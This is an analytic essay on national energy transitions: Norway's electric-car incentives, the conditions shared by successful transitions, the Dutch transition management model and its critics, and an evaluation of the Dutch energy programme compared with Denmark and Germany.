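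In Norway, fewer than one in a hundred new cars was electric in 2010, after two decades of incentives. Sales rose quickly when foreign manufacturers began to offer better models, and electric cars passed half of the market in 2020. According to the European Alternative Fuels Observatory's *Norway Hits 98% EV Share as Europe Enters 2026 Policy Era* (2026), their share for 2025 was 95.9%, so Norway narrowly missed its goal. *Gut 20.000 neue E-Autos* (2026) reports the newest monthly figure, 97.7%, or 20,196 electric cars, in November 2026.

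Norway has started to withdraw its support for electric cars. Since January 2026, buyers have had to pay VAT on any part of an electric car's price above 300,000 kroner. Many people rushed to buy before the change, and the European Alternative Fuels Observatory found that total car registrations in January were about 76% lower than a year earlier. But the tax change did not bring back petrol cars, and the electric share of registrations reached a record 98.7% in August 2026.

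The treasury bore most of the cost. Best Selling Cars Blog's *Norway November 2025* (2025) counted 137,887 new electric cars in the first eleven months of 2025. If each cost at least 300,000 kroner, the VAT exemption was worth more than 10 billion kroner, before counting the purchase tax. Much of the money went to people who could afford a new car. Norway had no large carmaker that stood to lose, and car dealers could sell electric models as easily as petrol ones.

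The programme has changed sales much more than the vehicles people drive. Electric cars overtook diesel cars in the total fleet only at the end of 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *EVs Take 98.4% Share In Norway* (2025). Heavier vehicles are also behind, as Ackx's *Norway's new cars are 98.7% electric. Its new vans are 44.9%* (2026) shows. Electric models made up 25% of new trucks in the first eleven months of 2026 and 5.8% of all trucks on the road, according to Øvrebø's *Hver fjerde nye lastebil elektrisk i år* (2026). A state agency pays up to 60% of the extra cost of an electric truck.

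### Which conditions recur

Six conditions seem plausible as explanations for these successes. Few of them hold in all four cases.

| Condition | Dutch gas | French nuclear | Danish heat and wind | Norwegian cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready technology | Yes; most homes already had gas pipes | Yes; a working American reactor type | Yes for heat, not yet for wind | Not until about 2011 |
| State control of networks or prices | Gas monopoly | State-owned utility | Heat planning, taxes, fixed wind prices | Car taxes and tolls |
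| Few decision-makers | Yes | Yes | Partly; municipalities and many turbine owners | No; every buyer chose |
| Compensation for losers | Jobs and retraining for miners | Tax revenue for host towns | Payments to turbine neighbours from 2008 | Little needed |
| Support outlasted elections | Yes | Yes | Mostly; weaker after 2001 | Yes |
| Incumbents gained | DSM, Shell and Esso | EDF | Partly | Car dealers |

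The clearest common factor is that each government controlled networks or prices. It could therefore change what millions of households and firms paid, or what they could connect to, without persuading each of them. The Norwegian case shows that this can work even when very many people make the final choice.

The speed of these transitions depended heavily on how ready the technology was. Dutch gas and French reactors went from announcement to a large share of supply in about a decade because engineers already knew how to build what was needed. Norway offered generous incentives for electric cars for twenty years before the cars were good enough for most buyers. Norway also subsidizes much of the extra cost of electric trucks, but three out of four new trucks there are still not electric.

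Having few decision-makers helped France and the Netherlands move faster, but it was not essential. The drawback was that people who could have objected to Messmer's plan had no formal chance to do so before construction began.

Compensation affected how people fared during the change more than whether it happened. Caldecott and colleagues describe how Britain cut coal-mining jobs from 237,000 to 49,000 between 1980 and 1990. The government offered redundancy payments but invested little in new work until the 1990s, and violent strikes did not save the mines. In 2012 the former British coalfields still had only 50 jobs for every 100 residents of working age. In Poland most miners chose a larger payment over retraining, and they were worse off in the long run than those who had retrained. A government can close an industry without looking after its workers, but the region may suffer for decades.

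Support that outlasted elections mattered most for wind power and electric cars, which needed decades of help. Denmark's pause after 2001 shows the effect of withdrawing such help too early. Norway kept its main tax breaks until electric cars dominated the market.

Incumbents gained to some extent in every case, and in the Dutch case they were partners from the start. Roberts and Geels (2019), in *Conditions for politically accelerated transitions*, argue that a key step comes when policymakers shift their support from the existing regime to the new technology. The Dutch state, for example, owned coal mines, but it earned more from gas and could move its own mining company into the new business.

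Roberts and Geels also compared the Dutch gas and Danish district heating transitions. In both, the old regime was already weak, the new technology had stabilised, and policymakers and business agreed on the change. A sudden event also drew attention to the issue in each country, the gas discovery in the Netherlands and the oil crisis in Denmark. The gas discovery provided an obvious replacement and allowed a quick decision, while the oil crisis discredited oil without settling what should replace it. Norway's programme shows that a government can also succeed without such an event.

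### How much four successes can prove

These cases were chosen because they succeeded, like the completed transitions behind the multi-level perspective. A real test of the six conditions would also need programmes that met them and failed. The few available comparisons are suggestive. Britain had North Sea gas and also converted its household appliances, between 1967 and 1977, but Sovacool notes that it never made the same wholesale changeover as the Netherlands. American utilities had access to the same reactor technology as EDF but cancelled more than a hundred orders. Many separate companies made the decisions there, but electricity demand also grew less than they had forecast, so the comparison cannot isolate one cause.

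In 1985 Brazil's ethanol programme would have counted as a success, but its gains did not last. After 1975 the government promoted cars that ran on ethanol, and in the 1980s these made up more than 90% of new car sales. Then oil became cheap, ethanol ran short in 1989, and buyers went back to petrol. Ethanol returned only after 2003, when manufacturers began to sell cars that could run on either fuel.

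Whether a programme succeeded also depends on the goal it is judged by. France came to get a very large share of its electricity from nuclear power, but with only about a third of the plants Messmer had planned for 2000. Denmark met its aim of moving away from oil, but did so by burning coal instead. The Dutch gas network worked so well that gas still supplied 45% of the country's energy in 2010, and replacing it became the next problem. How fast these transitions were, and when they began, is also disputed.

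Sovacool warns that the experience of small, rich countries may not transfer to large or poor ones. Norway and Denmark are both small and rich. Norway also bought electric cars that others had developed, and could not have made them cheap on its own.

The largest gap in the evidence is whether governments can overcome opposition from incumbent companies. The Dutch government gave the incumbents, Shell, Esso and its own mining company, a share of the new system. In France, the incumbent, EDF, carried out the plan. Norway had no major car manufacturer to oppose it. Danish wind power comes closest to steering against incumbents, because the law forced power companies to buy electricity from small outside producers. That support was the part of the policy that a change of government undid.

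## What is transition management, and can a transition be managed at all?

Transition management is a method for governments that want a transition but have not agreed on what should replace the current system. In 2000, Dutch officials wanted an energy system that emitted far less carbon, but they and their advisers disagreed about what should replace fossil fuels. With gas, reactors, heat networks and electric cars, by contrast, governments had something definite to promote.

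### Where the model came from

In May 2000 the Dutch environment ministry asked Jan Rotmans, a researcher in Maastricht, to study transitions and whether anyone could manage them. The ministry was writing its fourth national environmental plan and wanted a new approach to problems that earlier plans had not solved, above all climate change. Rotmans, René Kemp and two colleagues had less than four months and €83,000 for the study. Kemp and Rotmans (2009) give an insider's account in *Transitioning policy*. Derk Loorbach developed the transition management model in later years.

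Officials paid for the model and also helped shape it. They asked for a few simple principles, which the researchers at first refused to write because a list might suggest that governments can build a society from a blueprint. The researchers then offered ten principles, which the officials found too complex, and finally five rules of thumb. Under these rules, policymakers should base short-term policy on long-term thinking, look at several sectors, actors and levels together, treat learning as a goal, pursue new systems as well as improvements to the old one, and keep options open. The government adopted the approach in 2001, though the economics ministry dropped the word "management" because it sounded too much like command and control.

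The historical evidence behind the model was thin. The researchers drew on four past transitions, including the replacement of sailing ships by steamships. Of these, only the Dutch switch from coal to gas had been managed. That programme had a gas monopoly and a known fuel to sell, so it has little in common with the open-ended search the researchers recommended.

### The cycle

Transition management proceeds in rounds. Each begins with a transition arena, a small group that meets at some distance from the regime to work out what is wrong with the existing system. Rotmans and Loorbach (2009), in *Complexity and Transition Management*, want its members to be "frontrunners", meaning creative thinkers, strategists and visionaries who do not depend directly on the regime. They draw on complexity theory to argue that a small early change can have large effects later, but that a small group needs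 time and resources to develop an alternative before the regime absorbs it. The members also have to agree on the problem, which can be hard. For example, some people think organic farming is the only sustainable kind, while others object that it needs more land.

Next, the group describes the future it wants, 25 to 50 years ahead. Officials suggested calling this vision a "basket of images", because it should contain several possible futures and change as people learn. The Dutch vision for 2050 was a clean (with half the carbon dioxide emissions), affordable and secure energy system. Quite different mixes of technology could meet that description.

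The third step is backcasting, which means starting from the vision and working backwards to what has to happen first. If homes are to be gas-free in 2050, for example, builders have to stop installing gas boilers one boiler lifetime earlier. Participants combine this with ordinary forecasts to develop several transition paths. The Dutch paths for transport included hybrid engines, biofuels and hydrogen vehicles.

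Small experiments then test the paths. In the 2000 discussions, officials complained that most publicly funded experiments were demonstration projects, set up to prove that something worked. A transition experiment should teach its participants something, even if it fails. To get a Dutch subsidy, a project had to belong to an official path, involve stakeholders and set learning goals for every partner. Natural-gas buses in Haarlem were one such experiment.

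Finally, the participants review what they have learned. Rotmans and Kemp (2008) write in *Detour Ahead* that participants continue successful experiments and may scale them up, abandon failed ones, and adjust the vision and the paths if necessary. The rounds repeat until the options start to converge.

Loorbach (2010), in *Transition management for sustainable development*, sorts transition management into four types of activity, often called levels. According to *Explorative Transition Governance*, strategic activities use arenas and scenarios to try to change how people understand a problem and its long-term future. Tactical activities change coalitions, targets and plans. Operational activities are experiments, and reflexive activities are the monitoring and discussion that let participants correct the other three. Where the work starts depends on how far the transition has already gone.

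### Six steering problems

In *Assessing the Dutch Energy Transition Policy*, Kemp, Rotmans and Loorbach (2007) list six reasons why governments find it hard to steer long-term change and offer an answer to each. They call these answers "proximate solutions", meaning ideas about what to do that may not remove the problem.

| Problem | Why it is hard | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent goals | People disagree about values and about what counts as sustainable | Keep deliberating, and agree on a few features of the future system |
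| Uncertain effects | Nobody can foresee what a technology will do over decades | Assess and monitor it; prefer flexible, short-lived solutions that tie up little capital |
| Distributed control | No single actor can decide alone, and government is itself divided | Use shared visions and networks to coordinate, and leave room for local decisions |
| Political myopia | A transition outlasts several governments | Build agendas, programmes and organisations that survive elections and can adapt |
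| Short steps for long change | It is unclear which actions now serve a distant goal | Combine forecasts with backcasting, and run experiments |
| Lock-in | The new system may become as hard to leave as the old one | Support a portfolio of options |

Besides helping with lock-in, the portfolio lets people who disagree about the future each see an option they favour get support. Kemp and colleagues think this is why disagreement did not stop the Dutch from choosing paths. The portfolio also eases the Collingridge dilemma, because a government learns about several technologies before it commits to one. Left alone, markets would tend to favour whatever pays off soonest. Officials are supposed to review the portfolio regularly and stop supporting weak options. They may also decline the best technology available and pay for the development of a better one.

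This caution has drawbacks, because a government that supports many options gives less money to each and can put off a choice it ought to make. Kemp and colleagues concede that the Dutch portfolio was perhaps too broad. France made the opposite choice by standardising its reactors, which let it move faster but meant that the reactors shared faults. Governments have to give up some speed to keep alternatives open, and transition management firmly favours doing so.

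### At least twenty-five years

Transition management can proceed gradually because its designers expect transitions to be slow. In 2001, Rotmans and Kemp wrote in *More evolution than revolution* of change "over a generation or more". Kemp and colleagues put this at 25 years or more, a figure they credit to Geels's historical studies. Loorbach and van Raak (2006), in *Transition Management*, advise policymakers to look at least that far ahead when they design short-term policy.

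Much of the model follows from this assumption. Political myopia is a serious problem only if a transition spans many elections. Repeated rounds of visions and experiments also take time, and the Dutch platforms took six years to settle on their paths. Six years is tolerable in a transition that lasts a generation, but it would be more than half of a ten-year one.

Twenty-five years is doubtful as a minimum. The Dutch switch to natural gas, the one managed transition among the model's own cases, took little more than a decade. One could argue that it began decades earlier, when towns laid pipes for coal gas, so its length depends on the start date chosen. Most of the historical cases are also a poor guide to a minimum, because nobody was trying to speed them up.

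### The X-curve

The early model was mostly about building new things. In 2017 Loorbach and two co-authors published the X-curve, which gives the decline of the old system equal weight. The diagram has two lines. One rises as a new system grows out of experiments, and the other falls as the old system weakens and breaks down. *Explorative Transition Governance* describes what happens along the way:

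- **Optimisation and experimentation.** The regime is stable and improves in small steps. Packaging firms make plastic lighter or easier to recycle, while a few outsiders try reusable containers.
- **Destabilisation and acceleration.** The regime cannot solve its problems and loses public support. Alternatives spread to wider groups, and some leaders inside the regime begin to make room for them.
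- **Chaos and emergence.** The lines cross, and no system is clearly dominant. Some electricity companies have moved into wind and solar power at this point, and others have struggled.
- **Phase-out and institutionalisation.** People broadly agree on a direction. They end the old practices deliberately, and the new ones settle into laws, training and habits.

The sequence is idealised, and real transitions do not follow it neatly. Most of the transitions people hope for today, such as those in food and health care, seem stuck in the first two stages. Electricity and petrol cars are among the few that have gone further. Researchers know the last stage mainly from historical cases, such as Dutch agriculture. A society can also pass through all four stages and end up with a worse system, so a government cannot use the curve to choose a direction.

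### Who is the manager?

Shove and Walker argue in *CAUTION! Transitions ahead* that nobody can stand outside a system and adjust it, although the word "management" suggests otherwise. Policymakers belong to the systems they want to change, so they see only part of them, and their visions of the future reflect the society they live in now. Deciding where a system begins and ends is also political. Important transitions may also come from people with no interest in the official vision, as when air conditioning spread to countries that had done without it.

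Rotmans and Kemp reply that by managing they mean adjusting, adapting and influencing, not commanding. Rotmans and Loorbach admit it is paradoxical to consider societal change too complex to manage and yet offer fairly simple rules for influencing it, which they expect to revise as the system responds. This definition of managing is reasonable, but it makes the model harder to test. *Explorative Transition Governance* concedes that it is extremely difficult to tell how much any intervention contributes to a long transition. If managing only means influencing, and nobody can measure the influence, a government cannot easily know when its transition management has failed.

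Shove and Walker do not conclude that governments should give up. They agree with Arie Rip that an "illusion of agency" is useful, because people act when they believe they can make a difference, and their actions have some effect, though rarely the one they planned.

They also complain that the field concentrates on technology and supply and neglects everyday habits such as daily showering. Rotmans, Loorbach and Kemp (2007), in *Transition management: origin, evolution, critique*, answer that the two critics seem unaware of newer work on consumers. But the same three researchers admitted that year that the Dutch energy programme had neglected the demand side, so the critics were right about the practice, even if newer research did consider consumers.

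### Who elected the frontrunners?

The political scientist Carolyn Hendriks wrote of a "democratic disconnect" in the Dutch energy transition, in which networks of invited experts and businesspeople were choosing the country's future energy paths with little public involvement. Kemp and colleagues accept much of this, but reply that some groups declined to take part, including the largest consumer organisation, which felt it knew too little about energy innovation. They add that ministries and politicians still took most final decisions in the usual way.

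Even if everyone accepted their invitation, an arena's members would have no mandate to represent anyone else, because people are chosen for an arena for their ideas and their independence from the regime. Kemp and Rotmans recall that society was supposed to choose the visions, but the team never worked out how. They only felt that the usual experts should not do it.

Shielding long-term programmes from short-term politics also makes them harder for voters to change. The Dutch programme outlasted four changes of cabinet. According to Kemp and colleagues, it attracted little political attention in its first five years and stayed safely with the ministries. Parliaments can instead set long-term goals by open vote, as Norway's did for electric cars in 2017. This gives the goals more legitimacy, but politicians have to win the argument in public first.

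### What about power?

Meadowcroft (2009), in *What about the politics?*, argues that governing for sustainable development is irreducibly political, and expects the long-term transformation of energy to be messy, disjointed and full of conflict. Voß, Smith and Grin (2009) describe the design of such policy as itself contested. Shove and Walker add that taking part in a stakeholder process can neutralise opponents instead of giving them influence. Some people see a nuclear power station as part of a sustainable future and others see it as a threat, and a workshop will not necessarily lead them to agree.

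Kemp and colleagues, who designed the model, consider conflict necessary, provided it stays within bounds. But they do not explain who sets the bounds, or what happens when a powerful participant would lose from the vision that the others prefer.

The model's history supports the critics. The environment ministry wanted influence over energy policy, which was the economics ministry's responsibility. The economics ministry saw a chance to create new business, and its top officials insisted that companies be visibly involved. Peter Aubert, who led the work there, says he used the terms he thought would work and left out what he found too theoretical. The idea won support partly because each side could interpret it as serving its own aims. Later researchers have described how established firms use cooperation to slow change, but describing this does not give a transition arena any more power.

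### Can experiments displace anything?

Even many successful pilots can leave the old system intact. Shove and Walker noticed that researchers said much about innovation but little about how to bring about the "death" of an undesirable system. Kemp and colleagues concede that the Dutch programme had no method for scaling up its experiments and no plan to phase out polluting technologies. It relied on the market to displace fossil fuels.

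The X-curve adds breakdown and phase-out, which were missing from the earlier description of transitions, but it does not provide the means to steer one. A learning network does not control prices or infrastructure, whereas the governments behind the successful programmes controlled both.

Kemp and colleagues expected much of the outcome to depend on measures that the Dutch government had yet to choose, such as changes to taxes, regulations and special funds. Incumbents resist such measures, which makes them hard to pass. Experiments might help by creating firms with an interest in the new system, which would then lobby for stronger policy.

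German wind power gives this argument some support, because the early turbine owners formed a constituency for later policy. But they became numerous only after the 1990 law guaranteed them a market. Experiments may produce the first allies, but a government that waits for those allies to become strong before using its legal powers could wait a very long time.

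## What happened when the Dutch government tried to manage its energy transition?

In June 2001 the Dutch government adopted transition management in its fourth national environmental policy plan. It then ran an energy programme based on this model for about ten years, the fullest test the model has had. Several researchers, including the model's designers, evaluated the programme while it was running.

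The first three plans, which began in 1989, set environmental targets that the government negotiated with industry. According to *The transitions discourse in the ecological modernisation of the Netherlands* (Smith and Kern, 2007), industry met targets, but the economy grew by about 4% a year in the late 1990s, and the extra output offset much of the gain. The far more ambitious 2001 plan called for the country to meet its needs with a twentieth of the resources within a generation and to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 40–60% between 1990 and 2030.

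### Why the economics ministry took it up

Smith and Kern interviewed 27 participants and observers in early 2006 to find out how transition management had got into the plan. The plan's drafters copied parts of Rotmans and Kemp's report word for word, but nine ministries had to approve the plan. Rotmans and Kemp reassured them by presenting transition management as an addition to existing policy, so no ministry had to give up anything. The environment and economics ministers were unenthusiastic at first, but supported it once they saw they could gain credit for a measure the whole government would accept.

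The economics ministry, which was responsible for energy, became the keenest supporter of transition management. For decades its officials had run energy policy through close dealings with a few companies. From 1998, European rules opened energy markets to competition, and the ministry lost much of its influence over these companies just as the government was committing to lower emissions. Transition management offered a way to influence companies that officials could no longer direct. One official said that anything unconnected with market liberalisation would always remain a sideshow. The ministry also hoped the approach would attract international research spending to the Netherlands.

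The Dutch government began its switch to natural gas in the 1960s with a monopoly that it partly owned. When it later set out to manage its energy transition, it had less control over the energy system than it had a few years earlier, and it chose a method that did not require control.

### Platforms, paths and experiments

Most of the work took place in six "platforms", each of which brought together people from companies, research institutes, government and civil society to plan the future of one part of the energy system. Over six years the platforms chose 28 official paths. Some, such as hydrogen vehicles, would have required a new system, while others, such as "clean fossil fuels" and energy-efficient paper production, suited existing companies. The gas platform wanted the Netherlands to become the most sustainable gas country in Europe.

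About a hundred experiments had started by 2007. One heated buildings in Heerlerheide, a former mining district, with warm water from old mines. Others supplied greenhouses with carbon dioxide or built a factory to make diesel from palm oil. The main subsidy scheme for experiments had a budget of €35 million, of which the government had spent €25 million by 2007.

In the middle of the decade the government added two bodies above the platforms. A directorate of 30 civil servants from six ministries coordinated policy, partly because companies and other participants had pressed for it. A task force of 17 people, mainly from industry and the public sector, oversaw the platforms. Rein Willems, the head of Shell Netherlands, chaired it, and other members came from the energy companies Essent, Electrabel and Gasunie.

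The task force published an action plan in May 2006 and asked the government to double its spending on energy innovation to €2 billion a year. It also proposed a new coal-gasification plant and a new nuclear plant, to cut emissions quickly. Kemp and colleagues report that the platforms, which had not chosen nuclear power as a path, reacted badly. The established energy companies on the platforms therefore sometimes disagreed with those on the task force.

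### Who sat on the platforms

Smith and Kern obtained the platforms' membership lists and sorted the members by background. They counted people from municipalities, provinces and national advisory boards as "intermediaries."

| Platform | Business | Science | NGOs | Government | Intermediaries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green resources | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| New gas | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
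| Chain efficiency | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Sustainable mobility | 10 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 16 |
| Sustainable electricity | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Built environment | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| All platforms | 35 | 16 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 72 |

Business held 35 of the 72 platform seats, almost half, and NGOs held nine. Four of those nine were on the built environment platform, which had not yet chosen any paths when Smith and Kern did their research. The other five platforms had five NGO members between them.

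These numbers do not prove that established companies controlled the platforms. Business had a majority on only two, chain efficiency and sustainable mobility, and the count does not separate large energy companies from young firms selling new technology.

The way members were chosen is stronger evidence. The economics ministry turned to its existing energy contacts and appointed someone from business to chair each platform. The chairs then found the other members. Stichting Natuur en Milieu was the only environmental organisation that took an active part, and others kept their distance. Under the model, the members were supposed to be frontrunners who did not depend on the regime.

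According to *A Comparison of Energy Transition Governance*, top officials at both the environment and economics ministries made clear that they no longer wanted scientists involved in carrying out transition management. Energy researchers kept their seats on the platforms, but the designers of transition management lost much of their influence over how officials used it.

### What the evaluators found

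The economics ministry made the final decision on which experiments to fund. Smith and Kern found that the ministry applied its usual tests for technology projects: costs and benefits, likely company investment, demand, and a good chance of success. Requiring a good chance of success contradicts the model, in which an experiment is worth running if people can learn from its failure. Participants also needed quick successes to justify the programme, which made them even more cautious.

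Smith and Kern conclude that the programme was mostly conventional research and development policy within a longer-term framework. They blame the vagueness of the word "transition", which had also helped the idea get through nine ministries. The word could mean replacing the fossil energy system or spreading a few low-carbon products, and officials and companies with established routines settled on the second.

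Some interviewees were much harsher. One of the researchers behind the original report said that members of the task force came from the existing energy regime and obstructed radical change "more or less consciously". An NGO representative described plans for a working group on carbon capture as "the total corruption of the transition by the vested interests". These are the opinions of people who had lost arguments, but the researcher had good reason to want the programme to look like a success.

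Kern and Smith (2008) are more cautious. In *Restructuring energy systems for sustainability*, they credit the ministry with "considerable achievements" but warn that its approach "risks capture by the incumbent energy regime". According to de Gooyert, Rouwette and colleagues (2014) in *Energy Transition Dynamics*, Hendriks, who criticised the programme's "democratic disconnect", found that elites from government and the fossil fuel industry soon dominated the partnerships.

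The model's designers largely agree. Kemp and colleagues wrote in 2007 that established players had "a too great role" and that most of the experiments were fairly low-risk technical projects. The platforms learned little from one another, and officials used an old scenario for the energy system instead of developing new ones with the participants. Nobody examined the long-term effects of the different energy options in any depth. The designers also feared that the official paths would become ends in themselves once investment and regulation depended on them.

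Kemp and his co-authors invented the model, so their criticisms of the programme carry extra weight, but their explanation deserves more suspicion. They argue that the government followed the model only in part, which is true but also protects the model from blame. If a ministry that depends on established companies can fill the platforms with them and still call the result transition management, the model also has a weakness, because it describes who should take part but gives nobody the power to insist on it.

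It is fair to call the outcome capture, meaning that a policy intended to change a system came to serve its incumbents. But the ministry invited the companies in, gave them the chair positions and judged the projects by commercial criteria.

### No end date for the old system

Smith and Kern describe transition management as a theory in which governments protect new technologies in niches and put the existing system under enough pressure that it has to change. The Dutch government created the niches, but it introduced no taxes or regulations specifically to push the transition forward and set no end date for any existing technology.

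Smith and Kern point out that stronger measures would have brought the directorate into conflict with powerful interests in business and government, because the Netherlands had large gas and petrochemical industries. The state also earned a lot from gas. When it closed the Limburg coal mines, it had gas to sell instead, but in the 2000s no clean energy source was likely to bring it a comparable income.

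During the programme, companies decided to build three large coal-fired power stations, which opened in 2015 and 2016. The official paths did not prevent this, since one of them was to make fossil fuels cleaner.

The programme's ambitions had also slipped. The 2001 plan wanted emissions roughly halved by 2030, and the platforms' vision put this off until 2050.

### Results by 2010

Renewable sources supplied 2.6% of Dutch final energy consumption in 2006 and 3.8% in 2010, according to Bosman, Loorbach and colleagues' *Discursive regime dynamics in the Dutch energy transition* (2014). The average across the 27 EU countries rose from 9.0% to 12.4% over the same period, so the Netherlands fell further behind. Nielsen and Pedersen report that only Malta increased its share by less. They also report that greenhouse gas emissions from the Dutch energy sector were 15% higher in 2010 than in 1990.

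These figures are a poor test of the experiments. The first began only in 2005, and the method was designed to work over 25 years or more, so it could not be expected to change national statistics in five. The programme was also small compared with the rest of energy policy. The figures do show that the government had nothing else in place that worked quickly while the experiments ran. Countries that expanded renewables in this period mostly did so by paying producers for clean energy or obliging companies to buy it.

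### How the programme ended

For a few years the programme seemed secure. The cabinet that took office in 2007 made the energy transition one of its main policies and adopted a target of 20% renewable energy by 2020. By 2008 the programme had seven platforms and 31 paths, and a new board had replaced the task force.

The programme ended in 2010–2011, after a centre-right coalition took office in October 2010. The government replaced it with an industrial policy that concentrated subsidies and investment on nine "top sectors" considered crucial to the economy, including energy. It also introduced SDE+, a subsidy for producing renewable energy. The next coalition agreement, in 2012, did not mention "energy transition", according to Elektor's *Energy is too important to be left to politics*.

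Transition management was supposed to help long-term policy survive elections, and for years the programme's low political profile protected it. But that low profile also left it with few defenders when a cabinet lost interest, because hardly anyone outside the ministries and the platforms had taken part.

The country soon returned to negotiation. In 2012 and 2013 the Social and Economic Council, the government's leading advisory body, chaired talks between employers, unions, environmental groups, companies and ministries. Rotmans opposed the talks. He argued that Greenpeace and Shell could not agree on anything important and predicted that gas and coal would stay dominant until 2030. Forty organisations signed the resulting Energy Agreement in 2013. It aimed for 16% renewable energy by 2023, three years later than the coalition had promised.

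A Climate Agreement followed in 2019, with a target of cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 49%. Vandermeer's master's thesis, *The Inconsistency in the Dutch Climate Transition Governance Approaches* (2022), compared the plans of 2001, 2007, 2013 and 2019. She found that each combined stakeholder networks, long-term visions and experiments differently, which left the policies inconclusive. Her documents and interviews show that Dutch governments repeatedly redesigned a policy that had been promoted mainly for its continuity, but they cannot show how much this inconsistency affected emissions.

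### Where the Dutch share stands now

Renewable energy grew slowly in the Netherlands until well after the programme had ended, and then quickly. It supplied 20.2% of final energy consumption in 2024 and 22.7% in 2025, according to provisional figures in Statistics Netherlands' *23 percent of energy consumption comes from renewable sources*. Statistics Netherlands also reports that the share rose more over the previous five years than in any other EU country. The Dutch share was 8.6 percentage points below the EU average in 2010 and 5 points below it in 2024, when the average was 25.2% according to Engineers Ireland's *Renewables made up 17.2% of Ireland's energy use in 2025*.

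The 2025 figure is not strictly comparable with earlier ones because new EU rules count biofuels supplied to international shipping, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Renewable energy*. This matters in the Netherlands, which has Europe's largest port.

Rotmans's prediction about gas and coal has held up for energy as a whole but not for electricity. Fossil fuels generated 48% of Dutch electricity in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Netherlands hits record electricity production and exports in 2025* (2026). Coal generation was 70% lower than ten years earlier, although it rose by a quarter in 2025. Industry has changed much less than the power supply. Only 8% of manufacturers' energy use is renewable, and the chemical sector uses more oil than in 2000, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Energy consumption in 2025 was 18 percent lower than in 2000*.

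It is hard to credit the transition programme with the recent growth. Some of its experiments may have helped, but the growth came more than a decade later, when wind and solar equipment had become much cheaper and the government was subsidising renewable production through SDE+ and its successor. In 2019 parliament also passed a law banning the use of coal for electricity from 2030, whereas the transition programme never included a phase-out with a set date.

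### Gas, markets and subsidies

Besides capture, the most obvious alternative explanation for why the Dutch fell behind is gas. Oil and natural gas covered more than 85% of Dutch energy consumption in 2012, according to de Gooyert and colleagues. Elektor describes a report by three leading research institutes which found that the treasury relied heavily on gas revenue, and that chemical companies, greenhouse growers and power suppliers all depended on cheap fossil fuel. Cheap gas made every alternative look expensive. But Denmark also produced oil and gas in the North Sea and still got far more of its energy from renewables, so having gas is not enough to explain the Dutch lag. Gas wealth also helps to explain the capture, because it determined which companies and ministries had the most to lose from a transition.

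A second possible explanation is the opening of energy markets. De Gooyert and colleagues cite research which found that liberalisation and European integration drove most changes in the Dutch energy system, while environmental aims remained marginal. Smith and Kern add that competition shortened companies' planning horizons just when the government wanted them to think decades ahead. But the same European rules applied in Germany and Denmark, so liberalisation can explain part of the difference only if the Dutch implemented it differently. Nielsen and Pedersen mention this possibility but did not investigate it.

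Unstable subsidies are the explanation that best fits the comparison with other countries. Dutch governments relied first on voluntary agreements, then promoted demand for green electricity, then its supply. Investors could not count on any of these policies lasting. In 2012, a manager at the energy company E.on told Bosman and colleagues that its German head office ranked countries by profitability and stability, and that the Netherlands did not make the top ten. The economics ministry replied to such complaints that the industry itself had asked for many of the changes. Energy companies wanted the government to guarantee a stable climate for investment but otherwise stay out of the market.

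The subsidy explanation does not excuse the transition programme, however, because the programme was meant to give energy policy a consistent long-term direction. It had no authority over the subsidies that investors cared about. De Gooyert and colleagues, summarising Kern and Smith, report that the task force and its transition management had no substantial effect on energy policy.

### What the defenders can claim

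The programme's defenders have two main arguments. The first is that the government invited outsiders, and several, including the largest consumer organisation, declined. This counters the charge that officials deliberately shut people out, but it is a weaker defence of the result, because an organisation with few staff has little reason to join a technical working group chaired by someone from industry. Officials could have paid for its time or given it a say in choosing the chair.

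The second argument is that the programme put the idea of an energy transition on the national agenda for good. Bosman and colleagues found some evidence for this in 13 formal interviews in 2012, mostly with managers at energy companies but also with people from business associations and the economics ministry. The programme was over, but "energy transition" had become central to how these people described the future. They broadly agreed on cutting emissions by 80–95% in the long run, whereas cutting carbon had hardly featured in the industry's thinking in the 1980s and 1990s.

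People agreed on the goal but not on how to reach it. Most interviewees had in mind a slow change, with natural gas as a bridge, and wanted the European emissions permit market to drive it. One manager wanted to keep small local producers out of the energy market so they wouldn't "pollute" it. When politicians agreed on a coal tax in 2012, Shell and two other companies with gas interests supported it, as did the environmental group Stichting Natuur en Milieu. Owners of coal plants were furious, and the ministry's own representative called the tax unreliable policy.

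It is also unclear how much of the change in language the programme caused. The EU set binding climate targets in 2009, and Germany's rapid growth in renewables was worrying Dutch companies by 2012. Loorbach, who helped develop the model, co-wrote the interview study, though the study does not claim that the programme caused the change. The defenders are probably right that the programme made it easier to talk about replacing the energy system, but people had adopted the vocabulary without agreeing to anything that would cost them money.

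### Denmark, Germany and Britain

Nielsen and Pedersen compared the Netherlands with Denmark, which did not base its policy on transition management. The table adds the latest renewable energy shares to their figures. The wind indicator, from the International Energy Agency, measures the share of the gap between a country's 2005 output and its projected 2030 potential that the country closed in a year.

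| | Netherlands | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable share of energy, 2010 | 3.8% | 22.2% |
| Wind indicator, 2008/2009 | 3.9% (13th place) | 14.5% (1st place) |
| Energy technology as a share of goods exports, 2010 | about 3% | 10–12% |
| Energy-sector greenhouse gas emissions, 1990–2010 | up 15% | down 9.8% |
| Renewable share of energy, 2025 | 22.7% | 48.2% |

The Netherlands and Denmark both used taxes, regulations and subsidies for research and demonstration, which worked much better in Denmark. Nielsen and Pedersen say that explaining why would take a closer comparison of tax rates, subsidy levels and institutions. They also leave open whether the Dutch results reflect a flaw in transition theory, a flaw in how the government applied it, or a judgment made too early in a slow process. Denmark also had a head start, since it had been building up wind power and turbine manufacturers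 for decades.

They also found that Danish policy did not involve the public much either, which complicates the usual criticism of the Dutch. A commission of scientists and other experts drew up Denmark's long-term vision, and citizens played a very limited part in energy innovation. Hendriks's democratic criticism still stands, but a narrow circle of participants cannot be the main reason the Netherlands fell behind. Denmark differed in that it required power companies for many years to buy wind electricity at fixed prices, whoever produced it.

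Germany did the same on a larger scale. *A Comparison of Energy Transition Governance*, which covers Germany, the Netherlands and Britain, attributes German progress to a self-reinforcing process in which guaranteed payments drew in new firms, which then defended the payments. The main drawback was the cost, especially for households.

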